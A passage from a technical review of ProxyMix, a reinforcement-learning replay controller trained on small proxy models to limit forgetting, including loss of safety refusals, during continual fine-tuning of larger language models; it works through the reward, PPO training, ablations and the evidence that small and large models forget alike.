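| Writing (current) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 55% |
| Mathematics (later) | any | masked | 0% |

In a batch of 32, this gives about 11 safety examples, 4 code examples and 17 writing examples. One decision therefore sets both the total replay share (45% here) and how that share is split among the old tasks.

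The softmax tends towards heavy replay unless the controller learns otherwise. If all the logits were equal, every visible task would get the same share, and replay would make up three quarters of the data by the fourth task. For replay to fall to 10%, split equally among the three old tasks, the current task's logit has to be about 3.3 higher than each of the others.

ProxyMix masks future tasks because a developer fine-tuning a model today has no data for next year's tasks. Without the mask, a logit of 2.0 for mathematics would give that task 60% of the data during the writing stage. The model would then be training on all the tasks together, and low forgetting would be little evidence about continual fine-tuning. ProxyMix also excludes later tasks' losses from the state and from each reward, since either could reveal which old skills the next task would threaten.

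### What the reward pays for

At each check, the controller receives the reward

reward = −Δ_current − λ × mean of max(0, Δᵢ) over the old tasks + βS.

Δ is the change in a task's normalized loss since the previous check, so the first term rewards progress on the current task. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes forgetting. The safety score S, weighted by β, is the share of harmful requests refused minus γ times the over-refusal rate. ProxyMix includes S only when safety validation data are available.

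Continuing the example with invented values, suppose that since the last check the normalized loss has fallen by 0.30 on writing, risen by 0.20 on safety and fallen by 0.10 on code. The model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5:

- progress on writing adds 0.30
- forgetting costs (0.20 + 0)/2 = 0.10
- the safety score is 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.75, which adds 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

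The reward is 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.375 = 0.575.

The improvement on code added nothing to the reward, because the forgetting term counts only increases in loss. The reward therefore directly encourages the controller to prevent forgetting, but not to repair it. For example, with a single old task and λ = 1, if the normalized loss rises by 0.20 and stays there, the total penalty is 0.20. If replay brings the loss back down and it later rises by 0.20 again, the total penalty is 0.40, even though the model ends with the same loss and had a lower loss for part of the time.

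Random fluctuations are also penalized heavily, for the same reason. Suppose the model forgets nothing, but the measured loss on an old task varies a little from check to check. Normalization divides by the task's usual variation, so even tiny fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 1. If they are independent and normally distributed, the upward ones add an average penalty of about 0.56λ per check. Over six checks, this adds up to slightly more than the single penalty of about 3.2λ for the jump in refusal loss from 0.20 to 0.60 in the earlier example. The noise doesn't necessarily favour one mixture over another, but it makes it harder for the controller to learn from real forgetting.

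The safety term works better in this respect because it depends on the current level of safety rather than the latest change. If the model has lost refusals, the reward stays lower at every check until it recovers them. The safety term also keeps its full weight as the sequence grows, whereas the forgetting penalty for any one task shrinks because the formula averages over all the old tasks.

Shihab and colleagues give no values for λ, β or the over-refusal weight γ, which determine how much the term matters. (They list a γ of 0.99, but that is the discount applied to later rewards.) With a large β and a small γ, the controller could earn a high reward by making the model refuse nearly everything. Another team would have to guess these weights or find them in the code.

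### Two hundred practice runs

ProxyMix trains the controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Reset the proxy model to its original weights.
2. Fine-tune it on the tasks in order. Every 50 steps, measure the losses, choose a new mixture and record the state, the decision and the reward.
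3. At the end of the sequence, update the controller and a second network, the critic, which predicts future rewards from the state.

The critic provides a standard of comparison. A decision's advantage A is roughly the reward that followed it minus the reward the critic predicted. PPO makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If ρ is a decision's probability under the updated controller divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the average of

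min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where "clip" replaces any ρ below 0.8 or above 1.2 with the nearer limit. For a decision with an advantage of 2, raising ρ from 1.2 to 1.5 leaves the value at 2.4, so there is nothing to gain from a larger change. This stops one lucky training run from changing the controller too much. When Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, the average normalized score was 0.82 with these limits and −0.39 without any. ProxyMix also adds a small bonus for varied decisions, so that the controller keeps trying new mixtures.

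Two hundred episodes provide little experience by the standards of this method. If each task had 5,000 examples, as in TRACE, three epochs in batches of 32 would take about 469 steps, enough for nine decisions. The controller has no choice to make in the first stage, when only one task is visible, so four tasks would give 27 real decisions per episode and 5,400 in all. By comparison, Schulman and colleagues trained for a million steps on each robot task. With so few decisions to learn from, the controller may learn a rough schedule more easily than a fine response to each change in loss.

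As published, the algorithm calculates the reward after choosing a new mixture but before training on it, so the recorded reward reflects the previous mixture. The controller could still learn, because PPO also credits a decision with later rewards, but pairing each mixture with the reward from the next check would give a clearer signal.

### What the mask can't hide

Crediting decisions with later rewards also weakens the safeguard that keeps the controller from seeing future tasks. Each reward covers only tasks the model has reached, but PPO evaluates a decision partly by rewards from later stages. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, a reward nine decisions later keeps 91% of its value. If every episode uses the same task order, the controller can learn that safety needs extra replay at a certain point because the next task usually damages it. The controller can recognise that point because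 the state includes the position in the sequence and the progress through the current task.

The algorithm, as described, takes one task sequence as its input, and Shihab and colleagues don't report testing the controller on an order that was absent from its training. They may have trained it on several sequences, but ruling out memorisation of the task order would require sequences with unfamiliar orders. The state doesn't identify which task is about safety, so a controller could learn to protect the first task in one sequence and then protect the wrong task in a sequence that begins with code.

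A controller that had learned the order of the tasks would still help a company that repeats the same series of updates on several models. But it would be a weaker result than a controller that can handle whatever task comes next.

### A frozen controller that still reacts

After the 200 episodes, ProxyMix freezes the controller. During the target's fine-tuning, the program measures the target's losses every 50 steps, normalizes them and feeds them to the controller. If the target forgets code faster than the proxy did, the controller receives different input and can change the mixture. Ma and colleagues' AC-ODM also freezes its controller but keeps updating the controller's input from the larger model.

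ProxyMix's method section describes a controller that receives feedback from the target at every decision, so the caption that calls this "open-loop" control is misleading. An open-loop controller would apply a schedule recorded on the proxy, regardless of what happened to the target.

To test whether the controller needs to react to the target, researchers could record the average mixture at each point of the proxy runs and apply that schedule to the target without measuring its losses. If this worked as well as the controller, the benefit would come from a well-timed schedule, and reacting to the target would add little.

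### Removing parts of the controller

Shihab and colleagues tested reduced versions of ProxyMix on Llama-3-8B. The figures are averages over the five task sequences.

| Version | Average accuracy | Final forgetting | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ProxyMix | 66.9 | 8.6 | 85.8 |
| Without changes in loss | 64.8 | 10.9 | 82.9 |
| Raw losses only | 63.9 | 11.7 | 82.1 |
| Without the safety reward | 65.7 | 9.3 | 78.4 |
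| Fixed average of the learned mixtures | 63.2 | 12.9 | 79.0 |
| Hand-written loss-slope rule | 63.1 | 12.8 | 79.4 |

Replacing the changing mixture with its average lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and safety by 6.8 points, so varying the mixture during training seems to matter. This fixed version did about as well as the loss-slope rule.

Without the safety reward, the controller still clearly beat the loss-slope rule on accuracy and forgetting, but its safety score was 1.0 point lower. Learning to prevent forgetting in general therefore protected safety no better than a simple formula. The comparison with hand-written rules is uneven, because none of them received a safety signal. A loss-slope rule that added safety examples whenever the refusal rate fell would be a fairer comparison and much easier to build.

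As with fixed replay, the size of the safety effect is hard to explain because only one of the five sequences includes a safety task. The Pythia models used as proxies were also only pretrained, so without safety examples they would learn few refusals beyond any in the chat data.

The version with raw losses scored only 0.8 to 0.9 points worse than the version that kept normalization but dropped the changes in loss. This is surprising because normalization is supposed to let a controller trained on a small model work on a much larger one, whose losses are usually lower. The table gives no margins of error, and a difference that small could be chance. Perhaps the controller relies heavily on its position in the sequence and only slightly on the losses. A version that received the position and progress but no losses would test this.

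The text also describes a version of the controller that can see future tasks, but the table does not include its results, so the benefit of removing the mask is unknown.

### The replay trace

In the sequence that begins with safety, Shihab and colleagues recorded how much replay each old task received, averaged over seeds. Safety replay was highest at the start of the code stage and fell as training on code stabilized. It rose again during creative writing, when the change of style began to weaken the model's refusals. The replay mixture became more balanced during mathematics.

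Safety is the only old task during the code stage, so the fall in safety replay there means less replay overall, which a fixed share could not achieve. Safety replay rose during the writing stage, when refusals came under pressure, which also fits the purpose of the reward.

The controller increased safety replay before the validation loss peaked, which Shihab and colleagues interpret as anticipating the damage. A rule that only reacts would do the same, since the loss-slope rule starts to replay a task as soon as its loss rises. The controller would show anticipation if it increased safety replay before the loss began to rise.

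The controller could have learned even that from seeing the same order of tasks in earlier episodes. If so, a developer who knows which tasks are coming could write a similar schedule by hand, with extra safety examples at the start of the code stage and again when creative writing begins.

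## Do small and large models forget the same things?

A replay controller trained on a small model can help a larger one only if the two models tend to lose the same skills. Shihab and colleagues call this assumption forgetting mirroring. When a proxy model and a target model train on the same tasks with the same replay, they should have nearly the same vulnerability ranking, even if one forgets much more. In their tests, the rankings of small and large models correlated at 0.81 to 0.90. Other studies also suggest that rankings partly carry over between sizes. But much of the agreement could come from the design of the test, and very little of the evidence concerns refusal.

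### Relative forgetting

To compare models with different overall skill, Shihab and colleagues divide each loss by the score the model started from. If A_i(k) is a model's score on task i after stage k, the relative forgetting of task i by a later stage j is

φ(i→j) = (A_i(i) − A_i(j)) / max(A_i(i), ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the invented example from the first section, mathematics fell from 70 to 55 by stage 3, so φ is 15/70, or 0.21. Code fell from 80 to 71, which gives 0.11. A smaller model whose mathematics score fell from 35 to 27.5 would also have a φ of 0.21. A negative value means that the score improved.

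Dividing by the starting score doesn't correct for guessing, which gives about 25% on questions with four possible answers. A proxy that falls from 30% to 25% and a target that falls from 90% to 75% both have a φ of 0.17, but the proxy has lost everything it had learnt, while the target keeps about three quarters of its lead over guessing.

The formula also leaves out abilities the model had before the sequence began, such as a chat model's original refusals, because it starts from the score just after training on task i. To include them, researchers would have to start from the original model's score.

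### A rank correlation on six task orders

The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. If n items have no ties and d is the difference between an item's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested six orders of fine-tuning on code, German and science. The table ranks these orders by how many points each raised the attack success rate (ASR) without replay.

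| Order of tasks | Mistral, rise | Rank | Llama, rise | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 24.2 | 1 | 37.5 | 2 | 1 |
| German, code, science | 22.5 | 2 | 46.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Code, science, German | 21.7 | 3 | 27.9 | 3 | 0 |
| German, science, code | 15.0 | 4 | 18.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Science, code, German | 10.4 | 5 | 22.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Science, German, code | 5.8 | 6 | 13.8 | 6 | 0 |

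The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, and only 12 of those match the other ranking at least this well, so agreement this close would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

The models' results match much less closely in size. Llama's rise was 1.3 times Mistral's in one order and 2.4 times in another. A developer who knew only the Mistral results could have picked out the two worst orders for Llama, but couldn't have predicted how bad they would be.

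This is only suggestive evidence for forgetting mirroring. Both models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't include a small model. It also ranks task orders by the damage they do, whereas a vulnerability ranking lists behaviours by how easily a model loses them. And the six orders reuse the same three tasks. The two orders that end with science are the worst for both models, so the effect of putting science last accounts for much of the correlation.

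The same experiment gives a different result for single tasks. As the first task in a sequence, German raised Mistral's ASR the most (16.2 points), followed by science (13.3) and code (7.1). For Llama, the order was code (24.6), German (22.9) and science (4.6). The correlation between these rankings is −0.5. Three tasks are far too few to prove that the models differ. If four or five more of Llama's 240 answers after German had been harmful, its top two tasks would have changed places and the correlation would have been +0.5. Still, two models' rankings of whole sequences can match even when their rankings of single tasks differ.

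### The correlations for ProxyMix

Shihab and colleagues tested forgetting mirroring directly by training proxies and targets on the same five task sequences with the same simple replay. They calculated φ for every pair of an earlier task and a later stage, ranked the pairs by φ for each model, and compared the proxy's ranking with the target's.

| Proxy and target | Size ratio | Mean ρ | 95% interval | p-value | Gradient similarity |
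|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M and 6.9B | 43 | 0.81 | 0.70–0.89 | 0.006 | 0.79 |
| 410M and 6.9B | 17 | 0.90 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| 1.4B and 8B | 6 | 0.89 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.003 | 0.91 |

The last column concerns a possible cause of the agreement. Researchers can't directly compare gradients between models of different sizes, because the models have different numbers of weights. But they can calculate the cosine between the gradients of each pair of tasks within each model, which shows which tasks change the weights in similar directions, and then compare these cosines between models.

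Shihab and colleagues don't explain how they reduced two tables to one number, and the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose three pairs of tasks have cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the proxy and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the target, so the two models rank the pairs in opposite orders. The cosine similarity between these two lists is still 0.71. If the calculation also includes each task's cosine with itself, which is always 1, the similarity rises to 0.98. The reported 0.79 to 0.91 could therefore reflect either close agreement or very little agreement about which tasks conflict.

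The table of correlations also omits the most important pair, the 410-million-parameter proxy and Llama-3-8B, which it steers in the main results. This pair appears only in a scatter plot, without a correlation. The two tests with a 6.9-billion-parameter target stay within the Pythia family, whose models share pretraining data. The third crosses families, assuming that the 8-billion-parameter target is Llama, but its proxy is more than three times as large as the one in the main results. The tests therefore cover a large size gap and a change of family separately, while the main results depend on both at once.

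Agreement may also be weaker on some tasks than the averages suggest. Shihab and colleagues report that proxy and target agree less on medical and legal tasks, which they attribute to the small models' lack of specialist knowledge. They also suggest that large models may have interactions between skills, such as mathematics and code, that small ones lack. They don't give a correlation for each sequence, so it isn't clear how far the agreement falls in these cases.

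### How much agreement the test design produces

The five sequences have three, four, four, five and four tasks, which gives 3 + 6 + 6 + 10 + 6 = 31 pairs. Many of these pairs share a task. For example, the forgetting of safety after code, after writing and after mathematics is measured from the same starting safety score.

A more serious problem is that the pairs differ in the amount of training between the two measurements. In a four-task sequence, one pair spans three later stages (1→4), two pairs span two (1→3 and 2→4), and three pairs span one (1→2, 2→3 and 3→4). If forgetting builds up with further training, 1→4 will tend to rank near the top in forgetting for both models, and the three one-stage pairs near the bottom, even if no task is easier to forget than any other.

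An extreme case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a pair with more later stages always has more forgetting, and that chance decides everything else separately in each model. The pair 1→4 then has rank 1 in both models. The two middle pairs fall in random order, which adds 1 to Σd² on average, and the three shortest ones add 4. The expected correlation is

1 − 6 × 5 / (6 × 35) = 0.86.

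The same calculation gives 0.75 for a sequence of three tasks and 0.91 for a sequence of five. The average over the five sequences is 0.85, which is within all three published 95% intervals. Two models could therefore produce the reported correlations even if their forgetting had nothing in common except that it increases with further training.

Real forgetting is less regular. In the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, for example, ASR fell in 8 of the 24 later stages. Replay also slows the build-up. The true effect must therefore be smaller, but the published figures don't separate it from real differences in vulnerability. Shihab and colleagues could separate the two with their existing data by comparing only pairs that span the same number of stages.

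The choice of tests also influences what both small and large models appear to forget. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that most of the loss in earlier abilities after fine-tuning came from tests that require a written answer, including code, mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. Tests that don't require one were less affected. If a sequence mixes both kinds of test, the order of tasks from most to least forgotten might be similar for any two models because of the test format.

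The p-values don't settle whether small and large models forget the same things. Shihab and colleagues describe an exact test using "sequence-block permutation", which usually means shuffling the data in blocks and counting how often the shuffled versions agree at least as well as the real ones. If they shuffled which proxy sequence went with which target sequence, there would be only 5! = 120 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/120, or about 0.0083, which is larger than all three reported values. Sequences of different lengths also couldn't be exchanged, so only the three four-task sequences could be shuffled, giving six arrangements.

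Perhaps they shuffled the pairs within each sequence instead. That would allow very small p-values, but it would only show that the two rankings are related, which the effect of later stages would be enough to cause.

There is even less evidence for refusal. Safety accounts for only 3 of the 31 pairs, all from the one sequence that includes it. Safety is the first stage in that sequence, so it is also followed by the most training. The Pythia proxies started with only pretraining, so the only refusals they could forget were those they had just learned in the safety stage. These may be more or less fragile than the refusals a chat model learned from its developer.

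### Harmful data across model sizes

Better evidence on refusal comes from work on a related question, whether the training data that damage a small model's refusals also damage a larger model's. The clearest results are for SQSD, the method described earlier for scoring the risk of each training example. Wang and colleagues (2026) scored examples with one model, sorted them into five sets from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a second model separately on each set. The table gives the second model's ASR after fine-tuning.

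| Model that scored the data | Model fine-tuned | Set 1 (riskiest) | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 (safest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 55.1 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 71.1 | 33.6 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 42.6 | 27.3 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 or less |

ASR never rises from a riskier set to a safer one, although two sets tie on the 14-billion-parameter model. Five sets can be ordered in 120 ways, so a ranking unrelated to the larger model's behaviour would rarely produce this pattern even once. The ASR values are less consistent across models than the ranking. The riskiest set left the 14-billion-parameter model with an ASR of 55%, compared with 29% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

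Unlike most of the ProxyMix test, these results directly measure refusal in chat models that had learned to refuse. But the largest increase in size is only fourfold, and the smallest model has 8 billion parameters. The experiment also ranks the causes of damage, while a controller needs information about which behaviours suffer. The same set of examples could harm two models but damage refusals more in one and mathematics more in the other.

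Evidence from a wider range of sizes is less encouraging. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on general pretraining text, and found that it closely followed

rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E.

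N is the number of parameters, D the number of fine-tuning tokens and p the share of pretraining text replayed. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. α is always positive, so larger models forget less, but how much less depends on the text. α is 0.81 for a collection of old books and 0.32 for a collection of web pages. The largest model has 31 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the part of forgetting that depends on size shrinks by a factor of about 16 (31^0.81) for the books, but only about 3 (31^0.32) for the web pages.

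That difference is enough to reverse the order of books and web pages. With 3 million fine-tuning tokens and no replay, the formula gives a rise of 0.19 for books and 0.08 for web pages in the smallest model, before adding E. In the largest model, it gives 0.012 for books and 0.027 for web pages. Ranking all 12 kinds of text this way gives a correlation of about 0.64 between the smallest and largest models. Adding E raises the correlation to about 0.83, but E is published only to two decimal places and is larger than many of the differences between kinds of text. The models agree only partly, and this agreement comes from fitted curves rather than direct comparisons.

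According to the formula, replay can also change a ranking. The constant B measures how much replay helps, and it ranges from 263 for legal text to 9,135 for a set of mathematics problems. In the smallest model without replay, mathematics raises the loss by 0.64 and legal text by 0.15, again before adding E. With 1% replay, the increases are about 0.02 and 0.05, so legal text now raises the loss more. Shihab and colleagues measured their rankings under one simple replay scheme, but their controller keeps changing the mixture, so the ranking they tested may not apply when the controller is in use.

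Bethune and colleagues also tried to predict large runs from small ones. They fitted the formula on models of up to 334 million parameters and at most 3 million fine-tuning tokens, then predicted the loss for larger models and datasets with an average error of 0.83%. That percentage is relative to the whole loss. If the loss is about 3, the error is 0.025, which is about as large as the size-dependent forgetting calculated above for web pages in the largest model. Predictions with a small error in the total loss could therefore still misrank the much smaller increases caused by fine-tuning.

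Small models can also mislead developers who are choosing a pretraining mixture. As the previous section described, DoReMi produced different mixtures with proxy models of different sizes. Xie and colleagues believe the optimiser caused this, but even if they are right, a developer who used only one small proxy would not have noticed the problem.

### The same ranking with different amounts

Studies that compare abilities, rather than training data, show that the abilities' ranking can stay the same while the amount of forgetting changes greatly. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several models on five writing tasks in a fixed order, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. After each stage, they tested reading comprehension, academic knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the average percentage drop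 from the original model's score. BLOOMZ and Alpaca are versions of the pretrained models BLOOM and LLaMA that were also trained to follow instructions, and mT0 is a different kind of model trained on instructions similar to BLOOMZ's.

| Model | Reading | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 18.0 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 24.3 | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 27.6 | 14.6 | 11.1 |
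| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 26.8 | 18.4 | 13.6 |
| mT0 3.7B | 28.4 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 12.0 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 31.7 | 34.6 | 31.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 10.3 | 18.1 | 7.6 |

All four sizes of BLOOMZ lost the most in reading, then knowledge, then reasoning. The largest model lost roughly twice as much in knowledge and reasoning as the smallest. A developer who trained only the 1.1-billion-parameter model would have correctly predicted the order of the largest model's losses but badly underestimated their size.

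Earlier training seems to affect the ranking more than size does. BLOOM has the same size and pretraining as the largest BLOOMZ, but it lost slightly more in knowledge than in reading. Instruction training had raised BLOOMZ's reading score from 38.3 to 48.8, and both models ended at around 32, so BLOOMZ's score fell further. LLaMA and Alpaca also lost the most in knowledge. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only three abilities and one task order, but it matters for ProxyMix, whose proxies are pretrained models. If the targets are chat models, the most important difference between proxy and target may be chat training rather than size.

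Forgetting appears to grow with model size partly because the larger models started with higher scores. The knowledge questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ fell from 27.2% to 23.8%, while the largest fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both ended near the level of guessing, and the larger model fell further because it started higher. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the larger models' better starting scores explain the trend.

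Other studies differ on the effect of size. Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forget less. *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same trade-off between new learning and forgetting in Qwen 2.5 chat models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters trained to answer science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but still lost some of them as they improved on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* also reports severe forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though well-chosen settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting.

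These results may be compatible, because the studies measured forgetting in different ways. Loss on general text can rise only slightly even when a test score falls sharply. The training settings also differ. Bethune and colleagues used lower learning rates for their larger models and stopped training each model when it performed best on the new text, while Luo and colleagues used one learning rate and a fixed number of passes.

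The learning rate could affect which skills a model forgets most, as well as how much it forgets. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* describes a learning-rate threshold above which forgetting becomes catastrophic. If the same learning rate is below a proxy's threshold but above the target's, the target could suddenly lose skills that the proxy keeps. Shihab and colleagues list one learning rate for all their models, and it may have affected those models differently.

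Some evidence suggests that larger models lose safety faster at first. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The larger models' safety scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The unsafe answers were deliberately harmful, so the result may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning. But it means that the size of a safety loss may depend on when a researcher measures it, even if small and large models end at similar levels.

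Ji and colleagues explain the fast reversal with a theory that also makes a prediction about rankings. In their simplified mathematical model, a little further training affects what a language model learned from a dataset roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as safety training, the language model's fit to the safety data would worsen about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

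On this account, the most vulnerable behaviours are those learned from the least data. The order of vulnerability should then be similar in a proxy and a target of any size if they learned each behaviour from similar proportions of data. A pretrained proxy that has just learned refusals from a few thousand examples doesn't meet that condition if the target is a chat model with a long history of safety training. Because the theory rests on strong assumptions about the data, it is a better reason to match the models' training histories than a basis for forecasts.

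### An experiment that would settle the claim for refusal

A convincing test would start with chat models that already refuse harmful requests and differ mainly in size, such as the Qwen 2.5 chat models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Researchers could then add a pretrained Pythia proxy and a Llama target, as in ProxyMix, to measure how much agreement is lost when training history also differs.

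A better test would measure about a dozen behaviours in each original model. It should measure different kinds of refusal separately, such as refusing to help with cybercrime, weapons and harassment, because a model might lose one long before another. It should also cover compliance with harmless requests that look dangerous, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. Measuring every behaviour before training begins means that each goes through the same number of updates afterwards, which removes the main flaw in the existing test.

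Each model would then train on several harmless tasks without replay, restarting from its original weights for each task. A second set of runs would use short sequences of tasks, with each task appearing equally often in each position. Repeating both sets of runs with replay would show whether replay changes the ranking, as the scaling formula suggests it might. The researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each model size, so that all models learn the new tasks about equally well.

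For each behaviour, the score would be the share of its original above-chance ability that the model lost. Behaviours that the small model barely had should be left out of the correlation and reported separately, since a proxy can't show how fast the target will forget something the proxy barely learned. Each run should be repeated with several seeds, because if two runs of the same target correlate at only 0.8, no proxy can be expected to do much better.

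The overall correlation would still not be enough. Suppose refusal is the most vulnerable of 12 behaviours in the target but only the sixth in the proxy, and the other 11 keep the same order among themselves. Five of them each move up one place, so Σd² is 25 + 5 = 30, and

ρ = 1 − 180/1,716 = 0.90.

This matches the highest correlation for ProxyMix, even though the proxy badly mispredicts the behaviour a safety team cares about most. The researchers should therefore report refusal's rank for every model and training task. If that rank varied by at most two places across model sizes, forgetting mirroring would hold for refusal in that family. If refusal were among the first behaviours a large model lost but ranked in the middle for a small one, a controller trained on the small model could learn to replay too few refusals.

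A smaller first step would be to reuse the code, German and science tasks on a chat model with about 1 billion parameters. The six orders share their opening stages, so running all of them takes only 15 stages of fine-tuning (3 first, 6 second and 6 third). Measuring refusals as well as ASR would show whether the same orders are dangerous for the small model as for Llama-3-8B.

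## When a small-model controller works on a larger model

A replay controller trained on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters also worked on Llama-3-8B, which is about 20 times as large. Shihab and colleagues compared this method, ProxyMix, with ten others on their five task sequences. Llama forgot less and scored higher on safety with ProxyMix than with any other method except a controller trained on Llama itself. These results come from a single preprint and don't establish why the transfer worked.

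### Results on Llama-3-8B

| Method | Average accuracy | Final forgetting | New-task accuracy | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 48.9 | 32.6 | 72.4 | 54.7 |
| InsCL | 63.5 | 12.1 | 68.5 | 80.0 |
| ProxyMix | 66.9 | 8.6 | 70.4 | 85.8 |
| Controller trained on Llama | 68.1 | 7.1 | 70.6 | 87.0 |

The controller in the last row has the same design and training settings as ProxyMix, but its 200 practice runs were on Llama. ProxyMix closed 74% of the gap between InsCL and this controller in average accuracy, 70% in forgetting and 83% in safety. A controller with more than 200 practice runs might do better still, so the last row isn't a true upper limit.

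InsCL (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the strongest of the simpler methods, gives the most replay to old tasks whose instructions differ most from the new task's. It divides a fixed budget in proportion to this difference, so with a budget of 400 examples, two old tasks with differences of 0.6 and 0.2 would get 300 and 100. In the InsCL paper's tests on LLaMA-7B, the method kept 3.0 points more of the model's earlier performance than random replay did. In the ProxyMix experiments, it beat 30% random replay by 3.4 points of accuracy. The two measures differ, but InsCL doesn't look like an artificially weak baseline in the ProxyMix experiments.

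The comparison may still favour ProxyMix, which chooses both what to replay and how much. Shihab and colleagues don't report the total amount of replay for either method. Giving InsCL the same number of old examples as ProxyMix at every stage would show how much of its lead ProxyMix owes to choosing the right tasks.

The most direct evidence on refusal comes from the sequence that begins with safety and continues with code, writing and mathematics.

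| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Final forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-slope rule | 73.5 | 87.0 | 14.2 |
| InsCL | 74.8 | 87.2 | 13.7 |
| ProxyMix | 81.2 | 88.3 | 10.3 |
| Controller trained on Llama | 82.5 | 88.1 | 9.1 |

ProxyMix refused more harmful prompts than InsCL and answered slightly more harmless ones, so a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain its lead. It still failed to refuse almost one in five harmful prompts. The paper doesn't give the refusal rate just after the safety stage, so these failures could come from forgetting or from safety training that never fully succeeded.

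The inconsistencies in the main results, described in the first section, don't explain ProxyMix's lead either. If the figures for new-task accuracy and backward transfer are correct, InsCL's average accuracy should be roughly 62.0 instead of 63.5. The same calculation gives 66.6 for ProxyMix, close to the reported 66.9. Correcting both would widen the lead from 3.4 points to about 4.6. But some of the published numbers must be wrong, and readers can't tell which.

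### Other target models

Shihab and colleagues used the same frozen controller on two more targets.

| Target | Reduction in forgetting | Gain in accuracy | Accuracy, ProxyMix | Accuracy, 10% random replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.4 | 9.3 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.7 | 8.3 | 65.1 | 56.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8.1 | 7.8 | 63.4 | 55.6 |

The gains are similar across three model families, but random replay at 10% is a weak baseline. On Llama, the hand-written loss-slope rule gained 5.5 of the 9.3 points without any practice runs. It might do equally well on Pythia and Mistral, where the paper compares ProxyMix only with random replay. The paper gives no safety scores for those two models, so the only evidence that the controller protects refusal comes from Llama.

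The smallest gain was on Pythia-6.9B, the target most like the proxy. If the controller worked because proxy and target forget the same things, one might expect the largest gain there. But the differences are only 0.5 to 1.5 points, and some targets may have had more room to improve.

Ma and colleagues report training a pretraining controller, AC-ODM, on a 1-billion-parameter model and then using it to set the data mixture for a still larger target, a 12-billion-parameter model. After about 25 billion tokens, the larger model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss, so lower is better) was 4.24, versus 7.32 with an earlier adaptive method.

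Some of AC-ODM's other results look implausibly good. Ma and colleagues report that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens solved 72.6% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model three times as large solved only 27.3% after further training on code alone. Other researchers should reproduce these results before anyone relies on them as evidence for transfer.

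### How large the proxy has to be

The next table shows the results on Llama when the controller was trained on models of different sizes. It gives compute in units of one complete fine-tuning run on Llama and does not count the final run on the target.

| Practice model | Accuracy on Llama | Forgetting on Llama | Reported cost of practice | Cost implied by model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 63.8 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 4 |
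| Pythia-410M | 66.9 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 67.5 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.1 | 7.1 | 120 | 200 |

The 160-million-parameter proxy produced a controller hardly better than InsCL. Increasing the proxy to 410 million parameters raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and increasing it to 1.4 billion added only 0.6 more. A very small model may learn the tasks too poorly to have much to forget, which would leave its controller little forgetting to learn from.

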